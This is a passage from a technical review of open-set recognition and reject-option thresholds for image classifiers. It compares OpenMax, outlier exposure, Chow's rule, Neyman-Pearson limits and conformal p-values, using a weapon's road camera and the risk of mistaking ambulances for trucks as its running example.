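When a new object arrives, the system computes this probability for the classes with the highest logits and reduces those logits accordingly. What it removes becomes the logit of an added class called "unknown". If the system revises only the top class, the calculation is:

revised logit = logit × (1 − outlier probability)

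unknown logit = logit × outlier probability

If the method revises several classes, it removes a smaller share of the value from lower-ranked classes, and the total removed becomes the unknown class's value. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that the unknown class therefore gets a high value when the known classes keep little of their original values. Softmax is then applied to the known and unknown classes together.

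The ambulance has logits of 6.0, 1.0 and 0.1. If t is 2, s is 1 and k is 2 for trucks, and the ambulance's activation vector lies 3.5 from the truck mean, the outlier probability is 0.89. The truck logit falls to 0.63, the unknown logit becomes 5.37, and the final probability of "unknown" is 0.97. If the vector were only 2.5 from the truck mean, the outlier probability would be 0.22, the truck logit would fall only to 4.67, and the system would return "truck" with a probability of 0.93.

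Bendale and Boult expected the second outcome for some near unknowns. An unfamiliar species of shark can produce an activation vector too close to that of a known shark for the method to reject it, though its logits may be low overall. So they also reject an object when its final probability is too low. That check would not help with the ambulance at 0.93.

The method is better at catching artificial images built to trigger one class, because these rarely reproduce the pattern of related classes. It can also catch a photograph of a hammerhead shark altered to pass as a scuba diver, but it would miss one altered to pass as a great white shark, because the two sharks' patterns are too similar. An opponent who can choose the disguise would presumably pick a similar class. More generally, Zhao and colleagues write that methods based on extreme values often perform poorly when objects have very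 many features.

### Thresholds in "threshold-free" methods

A method that appears to need no threshold can still depend on a number someone chose. Liu and colleagues call their rule "parameter-free", but it uses the number 3. With 2 instead, the threshold for the varied trucks would fall from 3.5 to 3.0, and the system would reject the ambulance, which scores 3.2.

OpenMax can pick the most probable class, which also creates a boundary. With the numbers above, "unknown" becomes more probable than "truck" when the outlier probability passes 0.5, at a distance of 2.83 from the truck mean. Fitting the curve to more or fewer of the largest distances would move that point. A classifier with an "other" class has a similar boundary where "other" becomes the most probable class, and its position depends partly on how many examples of each class the developer included.

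Research papers often use measures that average over all thresholds, such as the one Vaze and colleagues report. These measures are useful for comparing scores, but a deployed system has to accept or reject each object. If a developer claims a method has no threshold, a reviewer should ask how far an object must lie from the training data before the answer changes, and which setting would change that distance.

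### Training on sample unknowns

An "other" class is the simplest way to train on sample unknowns, and its value depends on which samples the developer chooses. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "other" class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. For the road camera, training the "other" class on buses and tractors might do little to prevent an ambulance from being classified as a truck if it looks more like a truck than like a bus or tractor.

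Outlier exposure keeps the original classes and trains the network to be undecided about the sample unknowns. The developer minimises

loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct class) over known images + w × average of −ln(probability) over all classes and all sample unknowns

The second part is smallest when each sample unknown gets equal probabilities for all classes, or one third each with three classes. The weight w sets how much that part counts. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* describes a related pair of losses that also shrink the features of unknowns, which should reduce their logits too.

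Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the new-class tests that Li and colleagues ran. It did not help with handwritten digits, which look nothing like the sample unknowns they used. It also reduced accuracy on known classes under changed conditions by more than 10 per cent. A snow-covered truck is a known class under changed conditions, so a developer who trains the system to flag ambulances as unfamiliar may find that it recognises fewer trucks in winter. A reviewer should ask for results on both new classes and known classes under changed conditions.

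When real samples are scarce, a second network can generate artificial ones. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) adds such images to OpenMax. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that this helped with simple single-colour images but made no significant difference with natural ones.

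Gao and colleagues developed their own version for drone radio signals. They generated artificial signals, ran them through a classifier trained on known drones, and kept the ones it misclassified. They then retrained only the final layer on these and the real signals, and applied OpenMax. With 25 types of drone, they report an accuracy of 95 per cent without unknown drones and 96 per cent with them. The second figure includes correct answers on known drones, so it does not show what share of the unknown drones the system accepted. Retraining only the final layer leaves the features unchanged, so the system cannot separate an unknown drone from a known one with the same features.

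Zhao and colleagues point out that generated samples depend on the developer's assumptions about unknowns and may not represent real unknowns. For example, an artificial vehicle halfway between a tank and a truck may not resemble anything on an actual road.

### Disagreement between networks

A developer can train several networks, or make several slightly altered copies of one, and measure how much their outputs differ. The networks should agree on familiar objects, where the training data determines the answer, and disagree on unfamiliar ones. However, if every network has learned that a boxy body on wheels means "truck", they will all classify the ambulance as a truck, and their agreement will make it look familiar.

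Collecting more data on the known classes can make this worse. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using a method that estimates the uncertainty in the classifier's parameters. As they added training data, the estimated uncertainty shrank and the system became worse at detecting unknowns. With enough data, networks can agree on which known class fits an object best even when the object belongs to none of them.

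Zhao and colleagues added random noise to a network's parameters and found that its outputs changed more for known inputs than for unknown ones, the reverse of the usual assumption. Their system therefore treats a small change as a sign of an unknown input. A system built on the usual assumption would have tended to reject known inputs and accept unknown ones. The best threshold ranged from 4.5 to 13.0 across their three datasets, and they chose it using validation data that included samples from the unknown classes, which a developer would not have for truly new objects.

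### Whether a better classifier also rejects better

Vaze and colleagues found that networks that classify known classes more accurately also tend to separate them better from unknown ones. The correlation was 0.95 across three methods on standard small-image datasets. For networks of many designs trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were dissimilar. Within a single family of networks, it was close to 1.

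They used this to test whether specialised rejection methods are worth their complexity. A well-trained ordinary classifier with a maximum-logit score beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. When they gave a leading specialised method the same improved training, its average result was almost identical to the ordinary classifier's. A developer who presents an elaborate rejection method should therefore be able to show that it beats a well-trained classifier with a simple score.

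Their explanation rests on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. With unlimited data, the usual training procedure would produce perfect calibration, so more accurate networks should be better calibrated, and their low confidence should be a better warning. But calibration applies to images whose correct label is among the known classes, and an ambulance has no such label. *MetaMax* (2022) cites evidence that standard calibration methods perform poorly once unknown classes appear.

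The aircraft results from Chen and colleagues seem to contradict this. With a stronger network, softmax accepted a larger share of the high-confidence unknowns. The share accepted with the energy score also rose, from 93 to 98 per cent.

The two findings can both be true because they measure different things. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an older network gives high confidence to 300 of 1,000 unknown aircraft and accepts 144 of them, while a stronger network gives high confidence to only 100 and accepts 87. The acceptance rate among high-confidence unknowns would rise from 48 to 87 per cent, but the number of these errors would fall. The published comparison does not show whether the number of errors rose or fell. It covers a single dataset and does not hold the rejection rate of known aircraft equal, so the older network may have rejected more known and unknown aircraft alike.

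The evidence supports Vaze and colleagues on the average unknown object, but it does not show that a better classifier makes the most dangerous errors rarer. A developer who upgrades a network should therefore measure those errors again. Vaze and colleagues' results also depended heavily on similarity. Choosing unknown ImageNet classes that resembled the known ones lowered the result by 5 to 6 points, whereas increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6.

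The vision transformer, one type of network in their study, did not follow the trend, but its earlier training had included categories that the test treated as unknown. A reviewer should ask whether the same is true of any network that a developer did not train from scratch. If the network's original training data included ambulances, a test with ambulances is weak evidence of how it will handle a vehicle that is new to it.

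Chen and colleagues also propose a way to reduce confident errors. Their system checks whether the particular class that the classifier has chosen has enough evidence to claim the object. Before it accepted the ambulance as a truck, it would check that:

- the ambulance lies close enough to the training trucks;
- it lies clearly closer to them than to examples of any other class;
- most of its nearest neighbours are trucks;
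- it is nearer to the average truck than to the average of any other class, by a margin.

The system takes the weakest of the four results, so strong evidence on one check cannot make up for failure on another. It combines that result with a residual score, which measures how much of the object's features cannot be explained by the main ways known objects vary.

When the methods were set to reject the same share of known aircraft, this one accepted 7 per cent of the high-confidence unknowns, compared with 10 per cent for the best residual score and 33 per cent for softmax. On ImageNet, the figures were 34, 36 and 85 per cent. However, these settings also rejected 70 per cent of the known aircraft and 24 per cent of the known ImageNet objects. The method still applies a threshold to a combined score, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate unknowns whose features fully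 overlap with those of a known class.

### The argument that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot fix the underlying problem, because logits and distances do not measure whether an object comes from outside the known classes. Logits show how uncertain a classifier is about which known label to assign, and distances show whether an object's features are unusual. Training a classifier only on tanks, trucks and artillery does not reward it for learning what a red cross on a white background means, because the emblem does not help it tell those three apart. If the classifier's features contain no information about the emblem, no score computed from them can detect it.

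Part of their evidence comes from familiar images that are hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier's confidence in any one label is rightly low. Logit scores barely separated these photographs from images of unknown classes, reaching about 60 per cent on a measure where guessing gives 50. When they set logit-score thresholds to accept 95 per cent of known images, the thresholds also accepted more than 60 per cent of unknown images, on average across 14 networks and several test sets.

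To find the best that any score could do, they trained a simple classifier to separate known from unknown images using examples of both, which a real system would not have. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5 points short of perfect separation. The best practical scores did worse. Combining logits with distances helped on only some tests.

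They also reject modelling the known data directly and treating improbable inputs as unknown. In their example, each input is a single number instead of an image. Known values follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and unknown values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known data treats −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although −2 is far more likely than 2 to be a known value. Ranking by that model rates a random known value as more familiar than a random unknown one about 86 per cent of the time. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would rank lower values as more familiar and would be right about 92 per cent of the time.

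What matters, they argue, is how probable an input would be under the unknown distribution compared with the known one:

evidence that x is unknown = p(x | unknown) / p(x | known)

This is a sound argument against trusting any of these scores alone, but the alternative is also difficult because a developer needs a model of objects that nobody has listed to compute the numerator. Li and colleagues accept that an extra class works only if its examples represent the unknowns the system will meet, and that this is often unrealistic. They also accept that training on many more classes generally improves detection, which fits the trend that Vaze and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues start from a similar view, that high confidence does not prove an input belongs to a class, but still reduce the number of confident errors by using features from an existing network.

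Developers of a system that can trigger an engagement should give it more information as well as improve the score. They know that ambulances use roads, so they can make "ambulance" a known class that the system must never engage, and train the system to recognise protective emblems. A different sensor may also separate vehicles that look alike to a camera. The score then has to deal only with objects that nobody anticipated. The table below shows what each family of scores can do with them.

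| Family | What it needs | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Logits | Objects that fall between known classes | Objects that fit one known class much better than the others |
| Maximum logit, energy score | Logits | Objects that match every known class weakly | Near unknowns with strong features of a known class |
| Distance to class means | Features, class means and covariances | Objects far from compact, uniform classes | Objects inside the wide boundary of a varied class, or with the same features as a known class |
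| Distance to nearest neighbours | Stored features of the training examples | Objects in gaps between groups of examples | Objects with the same features as known ones, or close to mislabelled examples |
| OpenMax | Logits of correctly classified training images | Images with an unusual pattern across classes | Close relatives of a known class |
| Training on sample unknowns | Real or generated examples | Objects similar to the samples | Objects unlike the samples, and sometimes known objects in new conditions |
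| Disagreement between networks | Several networks or altered copies | Objects on which the networks differ | Objects that all the networks mislabel in the same way |
| Class-specific evidence checks | Stored features, class means and a residual score | Many confident near unknowns, at the cost of rejecting many known objects | Unknowns whose features fully overlap with a known class |
| Models of the known data | A separate model of the inputs | Inputs that are improbable under that model | Unfamiliar inputs that the model rates as probable |

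## Setting the threshold between false engagements and missed targets

Whatever score a developer chooses, someone has to set the threshold for engagement. A stricter threshold results in fewer false engagements, such as attacks on ambulances, but more missed targets. One way to choose the threshold is to assign a weight to each kind of error and minimise the weighted total. Another is to set a limit on false engagements, then choose the threshold that misses the fewest targets within that limit.

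### Chow's rule

When Chow designed his character reader, he gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct answers. Suppose a correct label costs nothing, a wrong one costs E and a rejection costs R. If the label has a probability p of being right, accepting it costs (1 − p) × E on average, while rejecting it costs R whatever the object is. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p) × E is less than R, which rearranges to:

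accept when p > 1 − R / E

If a bank loses 50 euros on a misread cheque and pays a clerk 1 euro to check it, the threshold is 0.98. If the clerk costs 10 euros, the threshold falls to 0.80. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. With three classes, the top probability is always at least one third, so the rule never rejects when a rejection costs more than two thirds as much as an error.

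Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the general rule, which is to reject when the expected loss from the best label exceeds the loss from rejecting. This lets a developer assign a higher loss to calling an ambulance a truck than to calling a tank a truck.

The rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true value is above 0.88 or above 0.96. This is of limited help for a weapon, because its threshold is likely to be near 0.99, and a developer needs a great many examples to distinguish a system that is right 99 per cent of the time from one that is right 98 per cent of the time.

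### Engage, refer or hold

A weapon that does not engage can either refer the object to an operator or hold fire. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a false engagement, 5 for a missed target and 1 for a referral, in invented units. Let p now be the probability that the object is a valid target. This is a stricter test than whether the label is right, because a farmer's truck can be correctly labelled a truck without being a valid target.

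| Action | Expected loss | p = 0.10 | p = 0.60 | p = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | 100 × (1 − p) | 90 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Refer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hold | 5 × p | 0.5 | 3 | 4.975 |

Engaging has a lower expected loss than referring when 100 × (1 − p) is below 1, so the system engages when p is above 0.99. Holding has a lower expected loss than referring when 5 × p is below 1, so the system holds when p is below 0.20. It refers everything in between.

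If the data link fails, the system can only engage or hold. The formula for two options, which *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) sets out, is:

threshold = cost of a false engagement / (cost of a false engagement + cost of a missed target)

When the link fails and the system cannot refer objects to the operator, these costs put the engagement threshold at 100 / 105, or about 0.95. The system would therefore attack an object at 0.97 that it would have referred while the link worked. The threshold also falls if the designers raise the cost of a referral to account for an overworked operator. At a cost of 3, the system engages above 0.97 and holds fire below 0.60, and at about 4.8 it stops referring anything. A reviewer should check whether the engagement threshold can fall in these ways. A safer design keeps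 the threshold at 0.99 when the link is down and holds fire on everything below it.

The referral cost of 1 also assumes that the operator always decides correctly. If operators approved 2 per cent of the non-targets referred to them, referring an object with a p of 0.5 would cost about 2 instead of 1.

### When the probability is wrong

These thresholds are only as reliable as the probability estimates they are applied to. Suppose the system gives each object in a group a 0.995 probability of being a valid target, but only 90 per cent are. The calculated loss is 0.5 per engagement, while the real average is 10, so the system should have referred them all. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* warns that fixed cost thresholds do not guarantee error rates when a classifier is overconfident. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule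 no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

Developers can correct overconfidence on known classes by comparing stated probabilities with results on examples they kept out of training. That does nothing for an ambulance that the classifier has no class for. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend Chow's rule to cover such objects. Their rule accepts a label when

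r + (A − B) × π / (1 − π) × g < R

Here r is the expected loss if the object is known, and R is the loss from rejecting a known object. A is the loss from accepting an unknown object, and B is the loss from rejecting one. π is the share of unknown objects among everything the system encounters, and g is the ratio Li and colleagues asked for, which compares how probable the input is among unknown objects and among known ones.

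Suppose 9 per cent of objects are unknown, accepting an unknown object incurs a loss of 100, and rejecting any object incurs a loss of 1. An image looks so much like a truck that r is only 0.5. Under Chow's original rule, the system accepts the image because 0.5 is less than 1. The extended rule adds 99 × 0.09 / 0.91 × g, or about 9.8 × g, to r. The system then accepts the image only if g is below about 0.05, which means the image must be at least about 20 times more probable among known objects than among unknown ones.

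π and g are difficult to find. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that no method trained only on known classes is guaranteed to come close to the best rule for every possible kind of unknown, however many known examples it has. A developer who sets a threshold using only images of tanks, trucks and artillery is therefore assuming something about everything else on the road, and should be able to state that assumption.

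### Limiting false engagements first

Many people would object to assigning numerical losses at all. A loss of 100 for attacking an ambulance and 5 for missing a target means that missing 20 targets is as bad as attacking one ambulance, and no fact about ambulances or targets makes that true. Engineers struggle with such figures even when no lives are at stake. Franc, Prusa and Voracek note that errors and rejections are often measured in different units, and *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) describes misclassification costs as often difficult to quantify.

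The alternative is Neyman-Pearson classification, in which the developer sets a maximum rate for the worse error and minimises the other error within that limit. With several classes, each can have its own limit, as in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026). For example, a commander could limit the system to accepting at most 1 in 1,000 ambulances and 1 in 100 empty lorries as targets.

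Franc and colleagues (2023) propose limiting the share of unknown objects that the system accepts while requiring it to accept a minimum share of known ones. Sometimes no threshold meets both requirements. In their test on artificial data, the method that scored best on a common open-set measure could not accept 70 per cent of known objects without accepting more than 20 per cent of unknown ones. Setting limits can therefore show that a classifier is not good enough, whereas a cost calculation always returns some threshold, even for a classifier that nobody should use.

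Those who favour assigning weights to the two errors can reply that every threshold already implies such weights. A system that engages only when its confidence is above 0.95 treats one false engagement as being as bad as about 20 missed targets, and at 0.99 the figure is 99. Franc, Prusa and Voracek support this reply up to a point by proving that minimising expected loss, limiting the error rate and guaranteeing a minimum share of accepted cases all lead to the same kind of rule, with the threshold in different places. Either error may also kill people, since a missile that a ship under attack fails to engage can kill the crew.

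If commanders raise the penalty for a missed target from 5 to 50, the two-option threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.67, and the system attacks more civilians because commanders value the targets more. A limit on false engagements, however, stays the same until someone with authority changes it. Testers can also measure whether a system stays within a limit, but no test can show that 100 was the right penalty for a false engagement. For a system that can trigger an engagement, the limit should come first. Penalties can then help decide which of the remaining cases to refer and which to hold.

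Meeting the limit takes more than adjusting the threshold until 1 per cent of the sample non-targets get through. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) warns that the true rate can still exceed the limit, because the sample may happen to contain easy cases. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) deals with this by ranking the scores of non-targets that the developer kept out of training and placing the threshold high enough to leave a margin. The smallest sample that allows this is:

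minimum sample = ln(accepted chance of exceeding the limit) / ln(1 − limit)

To limit false engagements to 1 per cent of non-targets, with at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding that limit, the developer needs a sample of at least 299 non-targets. With exactly 299, the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among them. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, the sample must contain at least 2,995. More training data can reduce the number of missed targets, but the developer still needs this sample.

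The margin covers only non-targets like those in the sample. A developer who moves the system to a new region needs some data from there. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) proposes a way to combine the new data with the old. If the old data turns out to be uninformative, the method does no worse than using the new data alone.

### Rare targets among many other objects

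A limit on the rate of false engagements can permit many of them. Suppose 10,000 objects use a road during an operation. Of these, 100 are valid targets, 9,000 are familiar non-targets such as cars, and 900 are unlike anything in the training data. A declaration here means the system accepts an object as a target.

| | Present | Accepted at a loose threshold | Accepted at a strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
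| Valid targets | 100 | 95 | 70 |
| Familiar non-targets | 9,000 | 9 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 194 | 80 |
| Wrong declarations | | 99 (51%) | 10 (12.5%) |
| Missed targets | | 5 | 30 |

At the loose threshold, the system finds 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly accepts only 1 per cent of everything else. But more than half of its declarations are wrong, because there are 99 non-targets for every target. Unfamiliar objects make up 9 per cent of the traffic and cause 90 of the 99 false declarations. If the developer had tested the same system on 100 targets and 100 unfamiliar objects, only 10 of its 105 declarations would have been wrong.

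The strict threshold prevents 89 false engagements but results in 25 more missed targets. It is the better choice unless a missed target is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false engagement. Even so, one declaration in eight is wrong. That error rate may be tolerable in a list that analysts check over several days, but not in a weapon that attacks without further human action.

The share of wrong declarations depends on how many targets are in the traffic as well as on the classifier. With 1,000 targets on the road and everything else unchanged, the share at the loose threshold would fall from 51 to about 9 per cent. With 10 targets, it would rise to about 91 per cent. A system's declarations can therefore become much less reliable as an operation succeeds and targets become rare, even if the software stays the same.

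Franc and colleagues suggest limiting the share of unknowns accepted when nobody knows how common unknowns are, and setting a minimum share of correct acceptances when that is known. Commanders will seldom know the mix of traffic exactly, so the limit on accepted unknowns is safer to build in. They also need to see that limit as a count, which is much harder to overlook than a percentage. The strict threshold wrongly accepts about 0.1 per cent of the 9,900 non-targets, which is about ten false engagements.

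### Repeated looks at the same object

The table counts each object once, but a camera usually captures it many times. At 25 frames per second, an ambulance in view for two seconds produces 50 images. If each image had an independent 1 per cent chance of being accepted, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. The same calculation applies to a system that keeps gathering images until one passes.

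If the strict threshold's 1 per cent acceptance rate applied to each image, and one acceptance were enough to trigger an engagement, the 900 unfamiliar objects would lead to about 355 false engagements instead of 9. To keep each object's overall chance of being accepted at 1 per cent, the rate for each image would have to be about 0.02 per cent.

Real frames are correlated, so the true figure is between 1 and 39 per cent. Correlation also makes it less effective to require several acceptances. With independent images, requiring three out of 50 instead of one would cut the chance from 39 to 1.4 per cent. But an ambulance whose rear doors look like a truck's may be wrongly accepted in ten consecutive frames while it turns a corner, and requiring three acceptances would not prevent the error. Developers should therefore measure how often the system accepts an object at any point while it is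 in view. They should also count return visits, because an ambulance that uses the same road every day for 50 days, in different light and from different angles, gives the system chances of error that are much closer to independent.

### One threshold or one for each class

If a classifier is overconfident about trucks and underconfident about tanks, a single threshold can accept too many doubtful trucks and reject too many tanks. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class to compensate for errors in the estimated probabilities.

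*Open-Set Plankton Recognition*, by Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues (2025), compared a single threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each class, using images of plankton from the Baltic Sea. Plankton species can look very alike, and the imaging instruments also pick up bubbles, fish eggs and species that the classifier was never trained on. The researchers tested five models on one collection of animal plankton and one of plant plankton, and repeated each experiment five times, withholding different classes as unknowns each time. They chose the single threshold that worked best on validation images, including some of unknown classes. They set each separate threshold at the same quantile of its class's scores, so that it rejected roughly the same share of each class's members.

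Separate thresholds gave slightly better overall accuracy than a single threshold on the animal plankton and slightly worse on the plant plankton. Averaged over the five models, the system accepted about 30 per cent of unknown images with either approach, on both collections. The changes were larger for individual models. On plant plankton, separate thresholds cut one model's unknown acceptance rate from 26 to 20 per cent and raised another's from 30 to 41. On animal plankton, the choice of withheld species affected this rate more than the choice of approach did, since the rate typically varied by 17 to 20 percentage points between repetitions. Kareinen and colleagues conclude that the difference between the approaches was not significant, and favour a single threshold when developers have examples of unknowns to tune it on.

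The quantile method can work with known examples alone, although the researchers in this study also used unknowns to choose the quantile. For a weapon, however, it balances the wrong error, because setting every threshold to reject 5 per cent of its own class evens out missed targets across tanks, trucks and artillery, but not false engagements. Those will still be concentrated in whichever class looks most like civilian vehicles, which on most roads is trucks. A developer who wants separate thresholds should set each one using the non-targets most easily mistaken for that class. The truck threshold would probably end up far stricter than the tank threshold, and the system would miss more trucks.

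### Tuning on stand-ins for unknown objects

A developer who has no real examples of unknown classes can use known classes as stand-ins. Pilarek, Musialek and Górska (2026), in *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning*, did this for a system that identifies people by the veins in their fingers, wrists or hands. They left some known people out of the enrolled users, treated them as strangers, and tried a range of thresholds. One of their criteria for choosing a threshold was a maximum acceptance rate for strangers, which is a Neyman-Pearson type of limit.

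Stand-ins suit this task because strangers' fingers are much alike. Even so, Pilarek and colleagues found that performance was sensitive to a change of dataset when training data was scarce. The road camera is a harder case. If its developers withheld artillery and tuned the threshold until the system rejected it, the threshold would be suited to rejecting objects with long barrels. An ambulance looks far more like a truck than a howitzer does, so it could easily pass that threshold. Withholding one type of truck and keeping the others would give a stricter and more realistic threshold.

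Recordings from the place where the system will work are another source. Franc and colleagues train a second classifier to tell known examples from an unlabelled mixture of known and unknown ones, and use its output to estimate g. The mixture needs no labels, so a week of footage from a roadside camera could supply it. In their experiments, this method did better than existing detection methods at the combined task of rejecting unknowns and avoiding errors on known classes. But the recordings show only what used the road that week, and fighting changes traffic, so ambulances, for example, may be rare until it starts.

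### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction replaces a raw score with a rank among known examples, and developers often present it as a threshold with a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the calculation. Suppose the developer keeps 99 trucks out of training and computes a score for each, with higher scores for more familiar objects. For a new object:

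p-value = (1 + number of the 99 trucks that score no higher than the new object) / 100

If only three of the trucks score at or below the ambulance, its p-value is 0.04, and a system that rejects everything at or below 0.05 would reject it. If the ambulance's boxy body gives it a higher score than 60 of the trucks, its p-value is 0.61 and the system accepts it.

The method guarantees that a real truck has at most a 5 per cent chance of rejection, provided it comes from the same conditions as the 99. This holds for any score, even a random number. With random scores, the software would still reject only about 5 per cent of trucks, but it would accept about 95 per cent of ambulances. The method therefore limits missed targets but not the number of unknown objects accepted. Listeners who hear "a guaranteed error rate of 5 per cent" in a sales presentation may wrongly believe that it limits the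 second kind of error.

Even for trucks, the 5 per cent is an average over many possible sets of 99. Bates and colleagues warn that a developer has only one set and may be unlucky with it. For a single set of this size, the true rejection rate would usually lie between 2 and 10 per cent. They offer adjusted p-values that hold for a chosen share of developers, such as 95 per cent, but these make unfamiliar objects somewhat harder to detect. The guarantee does not hold if all 99 trucks were photographed in summer and the system is used in snow.

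A developer can also compute a p-value for each known class and keep every label that passes. As Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe it for two classes, the system accepts the result only if one label is left. If both remain, the object is ambiguous, and if neither does, it is novel. The error rate of the accepted labels then differs from the advertised one. A set with both labels always contains the right one and an empty set never does, so all the other errors fall on the single labels:

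error rate of accepted labels = (overall error rate − share of empty sets) / share of single labels

Suppose the overall error rate is 5 per cent, and the system returns an empty set for 1 per cent of objects, both labels for 60 per cent and one label for 39 per cent. Empty sets are always errors and sets with both labels never are, so the other 4 percentage points of error come from the single labels, which are the ones the system acts on. Their error rate is 4 / 39, or about 10 per cent. This calculation assumes that every object belongs to one of the two classes.

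When new classes appear, even the overall coverage rate no longer holds. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show that a standard prediction set can contain the right label only if the object belongs to a class already seen. In their example, half of new objects belong to new classes, so a method designed to include the right label 90 per cent of the time does so at most 50 per cent of the time. To address this, they add a "joker" label, which stands for any class not yet seen, whenever the evidence does not rule out a new class.

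This method limits the number of new objects that the system treats as familiar, which ordinary conformal p-values do not. But the limit is a share of all objects, so if new kinds of vehicle make up 2 per cent of traffic, a system could treat every one of them as familiar and still meet a 90 per cent guarantee. The method also assumes that future objects come from the same population as past ones, so an enemy who brings in a new vehicle or disguises an old one can defeat it.

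Military research already uses such guarantees. *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* (Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio, 2024) applies them to target recognition in radar images, describing sets of labels that leave out the true target at a rate the user chooses. Anyone offered such a system should ask whether that error rate counts objects from outside the known classes, and how often the system returns a single label.

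A developer can also compare each new object with a sample of non-targets and have the system engage only objects that score higher than nearly the whole sample. The guarantee then limits false engagements instead of missed targets. This is essentially the Neyman-Pearson method. The guarantee covers ambulances only if the developer included them in the sample.

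## Testing rejection with objects withheld from training

The usual way to test how well a system rejects unfamiliar objects is to remove some classes from the data before training, then show the trained system objects from those classes and count how many it accepts as a known class. The result depends on which classes the tester removes and how the developer set the threshold, so a reviewer needs to know the test's design as well as its score.

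### How to run the test

For the road camera, the tester might withhold every image of an ambulance, bus, fire engine or tractor from training. Withholding only some ambulance images would not work, because the network could learn what ambulances look like from the rest. The tester then divides the withheld classes into two groups. The developer may use the buses and tractors to choose the threshold, but nobody runs the system on the ambulances and fire engines until the final test.

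*Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026), a study of software that recognises cows by their muzzles, describes what happens without this separation. In the first test, some of the "unknown" cows had appeared in training, and the researchers had picked the best version of the network using the same images they used for the final results. At a threshold meant to accept 1 in 1,000 unknown cows, the detection rate was 24 per cent, give or take 21 points. One or two scores determined such a strict threshold, so a single duplicate animal could move it. The revised test used 124 known cows, 50 unknown cows for choosing the threshold and 75 other unknown cows for the final results.

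The tester should write down the threshold before the final test and run that test once. If the system accepts too many ambulances and the developer raises the threshold in response, the ambulances become tuning data. The next test then needs classes that the developer has not seen.

The withheld classes should include both objects that resemble the known classes and objects that look nothing like them, and the tester should report the two separately. In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested networks on photographs of cars, with some car models withheld. An ordinary classifier gave a random car of a known model a higher score than a random car of an unknown model 88 per cent of the time when the unknown models were dissimilar to the known ones, and 80 per cent of the time when they were similar. A test that used only cows and bicycles would make the road camera look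 safer than it is.

Testers also need to vary the conditions. For radar, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists new imaging conditions, other sensors, changes in a target's pose or shape, partial concealment and jamming among what a good system must handle. The known and withheld objects should appear in the same range of conditions. If all the trucks in a test are in sunshine and all the ambulances are in snow, the system may reject the ambulances because of the snow, and the tester will think it recognised that they are not trucks.

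Gaps in the training data can cause a related error. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) examines radar classifiers whose training images show some classes at the test angle but not others. The classifier does worse on a class without such images when the other classes have them, and it mostly assigns that class's images to those other classes. Reporting only the average for each angle could hide this.

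Averages over classes hide errors too. Suppose a system accepts 20 of 1,000 withheld objects, or 2 per cent. If the test included 100 ambulances and 15 of the 20 accepted objects were ambulances, the system accepted 15 per cent of the ambulances. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) separates unknown organisms from bubbles and fibres, and a road test could similarly separate protected vehicles from shadows and debris. The tester should also record which label each accepted object received, because an ambulance labelled a truck is in danger wherever trucks are permitted targets.

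### The common measures

Most measures of rejection combine two rates, which both rise as the threshold falls:

unknown acceptance rate = unknown objects accepted / all unknown objects tested

correct classification rate = known objects accepted and correctly named / all known objects tested

Research papers usually call the unknown acceptance rate the false-positive rate.

The most common measure, which Vaze and colleagues used, is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of known objects that the system accepts against the share of unknown objects it accepts, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random known object scores higher than a random unknown one, so guessing gives 0.5.

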